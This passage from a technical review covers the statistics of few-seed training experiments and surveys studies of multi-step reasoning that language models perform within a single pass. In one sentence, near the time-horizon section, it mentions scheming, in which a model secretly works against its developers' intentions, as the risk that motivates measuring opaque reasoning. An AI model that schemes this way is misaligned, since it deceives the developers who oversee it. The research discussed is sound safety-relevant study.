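| Whether the network settles in a state that depends only on the input | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

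The best predictor in each column concerns the frontier, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise. But they go too far in concluding that measures of late loops don't predict generalisation. On S4 and A5, networks whose loops responded alike tended to do worse on longer inputs, and a strong negative correlation like this is also useful for prediction.

The high correlations on A5 are also weaker evidence about length generalization than they seem. Many of those runs were stuck at the second position, which their accuracy at the training lengths already showed. The parity runs are a better test because all of them learned the task. Their best correlation was 0.58, and with only 16 runs, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.84.

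The paper's main text gives the longer test lengths as 64 and 128, but its appendix gives 32 and 64. If the appendix is right, the comparison is partly circular, because a network that finishes 32 elements will naturally be accurate on 32 elements.

### Why small differences matter

Changing the seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, although changing the order alone can be enough to change the outcome. Even the type of GPU can matter. Sesodia and colleagues report that repeating a run on the same type of GPU gives the same result, but that runs with the same seed on different types diverge within a few hundred steps. This led some of their looped networks to solve chains of a different length. The cause was presumably rounding, since different processors can add the same numbers in a different order. So a seed isn't good or bad in itself, and Sesodia and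 colleagues treat their counts as samples.

A high learning rate could make such tiny differences grow. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is less than 2/η, and above that limit each step overshoots further than the last. The curvature often rises during training until it hovers around this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

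If two runs differ by one part in ten million and each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, the difference becomes as large as the weights after about 170 steps. Such growth would fit the divergence between GPUs, but Sesodia and colleagues didn't report the curvature. They also trained with a version of Adam, which scales the step for each weight, so the simple limit doesn't apply directly. Instability can't explain all the failures, because both looped and untied networks usually failed at the lowest learning rate.

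Runs that drift apart could still end up with the same solution if only one solution had a low loss. On S3, both common algorithms are nearly perfect at the training length, so there is little pressure to switch once a network has started on one. The scan models tended to reach a slightly lower loss, but the difference evidently wasn't enough to make the other networks switch. Goo and colleagues' networks likewise had similar accuracy at length 40 but very different accuracy at length 80.

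The failures on A5 need another explanation, since a stuck network has a much higher loss than a successful one. A more likely cause is the kind of plateau that arises when a network has to learn the multiplication table and how to chain multiplications at the same time.

Goo and colleagues provide some evidence that learning speed and generalisation vary for different reasons. They repeated their seven runs while preventing the added attention from sending a training signal back to the increments it read. Among the six seeds that reached 99 per cent accuracy at length 40, the standard deviation of the time they took to reach it fell from 5,610 training steps to 2,705. But the standard deviation of accuracy at length 80 rose from 8.3 to 12.4 points.

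### How little a few runs can show

Many of these comparisons use only three to five runs of each method. Suppose one method succeeds in all five of its runs and another in none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result this lopsided if the methods were equally good. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs succeed, and all the successes belong to the same method in only two of them. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

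| Successes, five runs of each method | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 0.008 |
| 4 against 0, or 5 against 1 | 0.048 |
| 3 against 0, or 5 against 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 against 0, or 5 against 3 | 0.44 |
| 1 against 0, or 5 against 4 | 1.00 |

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between looped and untied networks (5 against 0) at the highest learning rate Sesodia and colleagues tried, although the test can't show that weight tying caused it. The extra losses on the untied network's middle layers (2 against 0) may have made no difference to its success rate.

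A method that fails in all five runs could still work about half the time. If it works with probability p, all five runs fail with probability (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 2.5 per cent until p exceeds 52 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for 0 out of 5 is therefore 0 to 52 per cent. For 2 out of 5 it is 5 to 85 per cent, so the five GPT-2 runs provide almost no evidence about whether gradually lengthening the sequences favours one algorithm.

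Small experiments also miss real improvements. If a trick raised the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, comparing five runs with it to five without would give a p-value below 0.05 only 14 per cent of the time.

Some claims about training tricks hold up better than others:

- Zhang and colleagues' early practice on pairs worked on S5 in ten runs out of ten, which implies a true success rate of at least 69 per cent. Even against only four failures without the extra practice, the p-value would be 0.001.
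- Their warm starts on A5 worked in four runs out of four, against eight out of 22 from random weights, which gives a p-value of 0.03. But each warm start needed a network that had already learned the task, so the method doesn't remove the cost of finding one.
- They report that untied or mostly untied networks with the same number of parameters as the looped one failed on A5 in nine runs out of nine. If the true success rate were eight in 22, three runs in a row would fail 26 per cent of the time and nine in a row 1.7 per cent. The combined result is fairly convincing, but the three runs of any one design are not.

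The evidence that Goo and colleagues' correction narrows the spread is weaker than it looks from the standard deviations. An F-test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it assumes that results follow a bell curve, and four of the seven baseline runs cluster near 85 per cent with the rest far below. The Brown–Forsythe test, which compares distances from the median and is better suited to such data, gives a p-value of about 0.24. Goo and colleagues also chose the size of the correction partly because it gave a small spread in the first three seeds. In the four seeds they added afterwards, the standard deviation was still lower with the correction, at 9.9 points against 25.2 for the baseline, so the choice doesn't explain the whole reduction.

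Liu and colleagues generally report only the best of 20 runs, which makes such calculations impossible. A method that works in only 10 per cent of runs has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Long's claims have the same problem because they come without counts of runs. If "always memorized" describes five runs, untied networks trained with every-token loss might still learn the sequential algorithm half the time, so nobody can tell whether weighting the examples helped.

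### Checking every run

A sound report gives the number of seeds and the outcome of every run, including the failures. Goo and colleagues do this, so readers can see that their median fell. It also helps to define success in advance, name the hardware, and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

Success counts don't show which algorithm each run learned. If a quarter of all runs used a different algorithm, a researcher who examined one network would have a 75 per cent chance of missing it, and one who examined five would have a 24 per cent chance. Fully analysing every network may be too much work, but a quick test on each, such as replacing one marker's vector in networks like Long's, could sort them into groups. Researchers could then study one network from each group closely.

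## What language models trained on text do within a single pass

A language model trained on ordinary text usually has dozens of layers, so depth alone shouldn't stop it from answering a question that takes two or three steps. But it is trained with a loss on every token, and nobody controls how often each kind of step appears in the text. Researchers study what such a model does in a single pass by making it answer immediately, then either looking inside the network or comparing its scores on questions with different numbers of steps.

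### Two facts in sequence

Much of this research uses questions that combine two facts stored in the weights. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts like the earlier one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. To exclude lucky guesses, they dropped any prompt that a model could still answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of".

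They read the models' vectors with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into an unrelated prompt, where the model names and describes whatever the vector represents. It can detect a person or place in early layers where the logit lens cannot. In a 40-layer version of Llama 2, on questions the model got right, the intermediate entity (Lennon in the example) first became readable at the last word of its description, and the final answer at the last word of the question, on average at layers 7.7 and 16.9 respectively. This looks like a two-step sequential algorithm, though Patchscopes found the intermediate entity in only 49 per cent of these cases, so the model may have answered some of the others in a different way.

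As in Kohli and colleagues' untied networks, the second step would fail if only the early layers stored the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the model from there, so that the vector passed through the early layers again. For up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This test is lenient, since a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and only one has to work.

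They also report that the intermediate entity generally appeared later when the model failed. The averages show this in only four of the six models, most clearly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed and 8.9 when it succeeded. Lateness probably explains some failures, but not all. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate entity correctly but its higher layers often didn't use it.

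### Answers that appear before the steps

Longer chains don't fit this picture as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions that combine up to four facts. The table shows the average layer at which entities first became readable in Llama 3 8B, on questions the model answered correctly.

| Facts in the question | First intermediate entity | Final answer |
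|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

On four-fact questions, the answer appeared before the entity that a step-by-step method would need first. Filtering out noisy readings did not change this reversed order. The reversal was less clear in GPT-J, an older model. Its answers to four-fact questions became readable at layer 9.5, after all three intermediate entities had appeared at the question's subject. But GPT-J got only 42 of those questions right.

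Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including the likely answer, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. This is closer to a lookup table than to a scan, because the model associates the question directly with its answer. A more ordinary explanation is that many long chains end in something easy to guess, such as a country. The answer read from the early layers would then be a guess, and the model could still work through some of the steps before finalizing it.

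### Facts learned apart

A model can also get a two-fact question right because its training text contained the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same document, so they exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

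Using invented facts allows tighter control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, couldn't combine two of them but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. One untested explanation is that pretraining had stored the real facts in more layers, including the later layers where the second fact is looked up.

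In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of the training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a workplace and other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. Small GPT-2 models trained on these biographies correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born. A model six times larger did no better.

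They then added pretraining text that combined two facts, but only about some of the people. After fine-tuning on questions about a portion of that group, they tested the rest of the group, along with people who had never appeared in a combined fact:

| Added text | Two-fact accuracy, others in the group | Two-fact accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the intermediate person | 54% | 1% |
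| The same, as structured data | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the intermediate person | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds, in both formats | 76% | 1% |

The same network can therefore score 1 or 76 per cent depending on its pretraining text, so a failure to combine facts doesn't by itself show that gradient descent is biased against sequential algorithms. Missing knowledge can't explain the bottom right figure, because that model correctly answered 82 per cent of single-fact questions about those people.

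The successful models may not have learned to take two steps. Text that leaves out the intermediate person states the combined fact directly, so a model could store "the birthday of Anna's friend" as one more fact about Anna. Accuracy on three-fact questions never rose above 2 per cent, as one would expect if the models had stored two-fact combinations. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable rule.

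They call exposure to combined facts in pretraining a necessary condition. That is too strong for transformers in general, since Kohli and colleagues' looped networks learned to combine facts that had appeared only separately in training. Longer chains may still need far more data. Karmim and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which the training data needed to answer without written steps grew exponentially with the number of facts to be combined.

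### What the newest models can do

Recent models do much better than this on real facts. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* tests them on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few documents mention Tesla and radon together, so the models are unlikely to have stored the answer. Without writing out any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-fact questions and 34 per cent of three-fact questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent.

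Accuracy falls faster with each added step than it would if every step were equally reliable. If Gemini 3 Pro's 60 per cent came from two independent, equally reliable steps, each would succeed 77 per cent of the time, and three would all succeed 46 per cent of the time. The same calculation predicts 17 per cent for Opus 4. Actual accuracy is lower, which fits the idea that later steps have fewer useful layers left, although the three-fact questions may also involve harder facts.

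A broader measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning. The paper's median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's new model was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with clear gains on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of look-ups.

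That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves few hard questions for fitting the curve. Six of the benchmarks also require longer outputs, so they don't measure a single pass. Minutes of human work don't translate into a number of steps either, because a multiplication that takes a person several minutes with pencil and paper contains many small products that a network could compute in parallel. The results make it unsafe to assume that a language model can manage only two or three dependent steps in a pass, but they don't show which algorithm Astra uses.

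Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* explains the interest in such measurements by calling opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions.

### Sums without carrying

Arithmetic is easier to study than general knowledge because the schoolbook method has known intermediate values. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total. Another found its last digit, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. A total near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95, so the model got the right answer without adding the units and carrying a 1.

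The last-digit pathway is a small lookup table. It needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and each entry works for any two numbers ending in those digits. A table of whole sums would need 10,000 entries for numbers up to 99. The whole method is a parallel shortcut that uses stored answers for one part.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a looser version of this in several open models. Individual feed-forward units responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the scores of all the answers that fitted their pattern. No unit could solve the problem alone, but the correct answer fitted the most patterns and so got the highest total. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a general algorithm and plain memorisation.

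These mechanisms resemble those in the small networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on addition, which learned the approximate size of a sum before its units digit. Text-trained models may use them for the same reason, because each pattern slightly improves the guess even without the others. However, short sums can be computed with little need for sequential steps. A long calculation in which each operation changes the next would better test whether models compute in sequence.

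### Whether harder questions use more layers

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no evidence that models use more layers for longer chains of steps, as they should if they take the steps in successive layers. Layers in the second half of a model added much less to the residual stream than earlier ones, and the models didn't seem to use later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-step questions.

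In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) object that such measurements average over every token of an answer. They tested pretrained models on short stories about families, in which a chain of 2 to 10 relations determines how two people are related. The answer is always a single word, such as "grandson".

In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens detected the right answers several layers earlier for easy stories than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also poor at the task. Patching showed that information about a relation moved from its own word to later words at earlier layers in longer stories than in shorter ones, so the models generally spread this work across more layers. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited.

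Fine-tuning made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, with loss only on the answers, either changing all the weights or adding a small trainable correction to the attention weights. In the fully fine-tuned models, answers to longer stories became readable in later layers, especially in larger models. These models also lost some of their general language-modeling ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training. Models with the small correction kept both abilities, although their answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had already used all their layers on the training lengths and had none left for longer stories.

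A model can use more layers for longer stories without resolving one relation per layer. In one of their examples, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. A model can answer that Juan is Kenneth's grandson by counting two generations down and identifying Juan as male, without working out how Jim or Adrian is related to Kenneth. Attention could do this count in one layer, much as it counts reflections in D3. The count can't distinguish a father from an uncle, so it doesn't solve every story. But sibling relations usually leave the answer unchanged, and the longest stories contain more of them, so ten relations may require far fewer than ten dependent steps.

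### Loops in pretrained models

Small looped networks with enough loops often advance about one step per loop, so pretrained looped models are a natural place to look for sequential computation. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which has two initial layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two final layers. With 16 loops, its effective depth is 68 layers.

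Lu and colleagues gave the model problems with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and told it to answer straight away. It got only 19 per cent of 2,000 problems right. They analysed 67 correct answers in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model worked step by step, 6 should become a likely output before 7 does. Instead, both results rose quickly in rank in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped ranks around the sixth loop, which the researchers say might mean the model re-evaluates its answer.

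Extra loops also added little accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and didn't improve further with up to 256. With written steps and 64 loops, accuracy was 24.9 per cent under strict marking. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning across loops but don't rule it out.

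The arithmetic test may be too easy to reveal such reasoning even if the model is capable of it. Each problem has three digits and two operations, with three choices for each operation, which gives 9,000 combinations for each placement of the brackets. A model could have memorized the answers to many of these, and this is most likely for the 67 problems it got right.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared Huginn with three other looped models: Ouro, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops after pretraining. Ordinary language models tend to work in stages. Attention first mixes information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for many tasks, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token. In the looped models, each loop went through a similar sequence. Huginn was a partial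 exception because its pattern of mixing did not match that of any known ordinary model.

Each loop therefore looks more like a short pass through a whole model than like a fixed slice of a deeper one. This is consistent with one step per loop, since a single step could also involve fetching information, combining it and preparing an output. But it doesn't confirm it, because the stages describe how a layer generally behaves, not which intermediate result it computes.

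Three of the four models also settled quickly, with each layer in the block producing nearly the same vectors on every loop after the first few. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. To study the effect of settling, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, controlled how much of the old vector carried over directly to the next loop. With ρ = 0.25, only about 0.4 per cent of the original vector survives four loops by this route, whereas with ρ = 1 all of it does. The network with ρ = 0.25 stayed stable well beyond the 16 loops allowed in training, but the one with ρ = 1 became unstable and its predictions got worse.

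Settling makes extra loops safe, but a settled model can't use them for further steps, so if it settles before finishing a long calculation, it will never finish. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Huginn showed no staircase when their own small networks did. One is the method used to read its internal vectors. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens and a variant that first passes the vector through Huginn's final layers, but not linear probes, which found the staircase more reliably in the small networks. Huginn's readings also depended heavily on the method. The outputs of the fourth layer in its block looked like unrelated words under the logit lens but like numbers under the variant.

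The other is training. Huginn's number of loops varied between training steps, and the gradient covered only the last eight loops. Each small network trained with a fixed number of loops, and its pace adapted to that number. Varying the number may remove the pressure to settle on a particular pace. But it can't by itself prevent step-by-step computation, because ALBERT followed longer chains of plus and minus signs when its number of loops varied in training. The shortened gradient or the data may explain the difference, but nobody has yet trained a small network under Huginn's conditions to separate them.

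Even with better probes, researchers would need to know which intermediate results to look for and when. The cycle task has one correct node after each hop, but a word problem about the cost of three pens and four notebooks has no fixed order of steps. A model could calculate the price of the pens first, the notebooks first, or both at once, and get the right total each way. If a probe failed to find the price of the pens in an early loop, the model might still have computed it later or reached the total another way.
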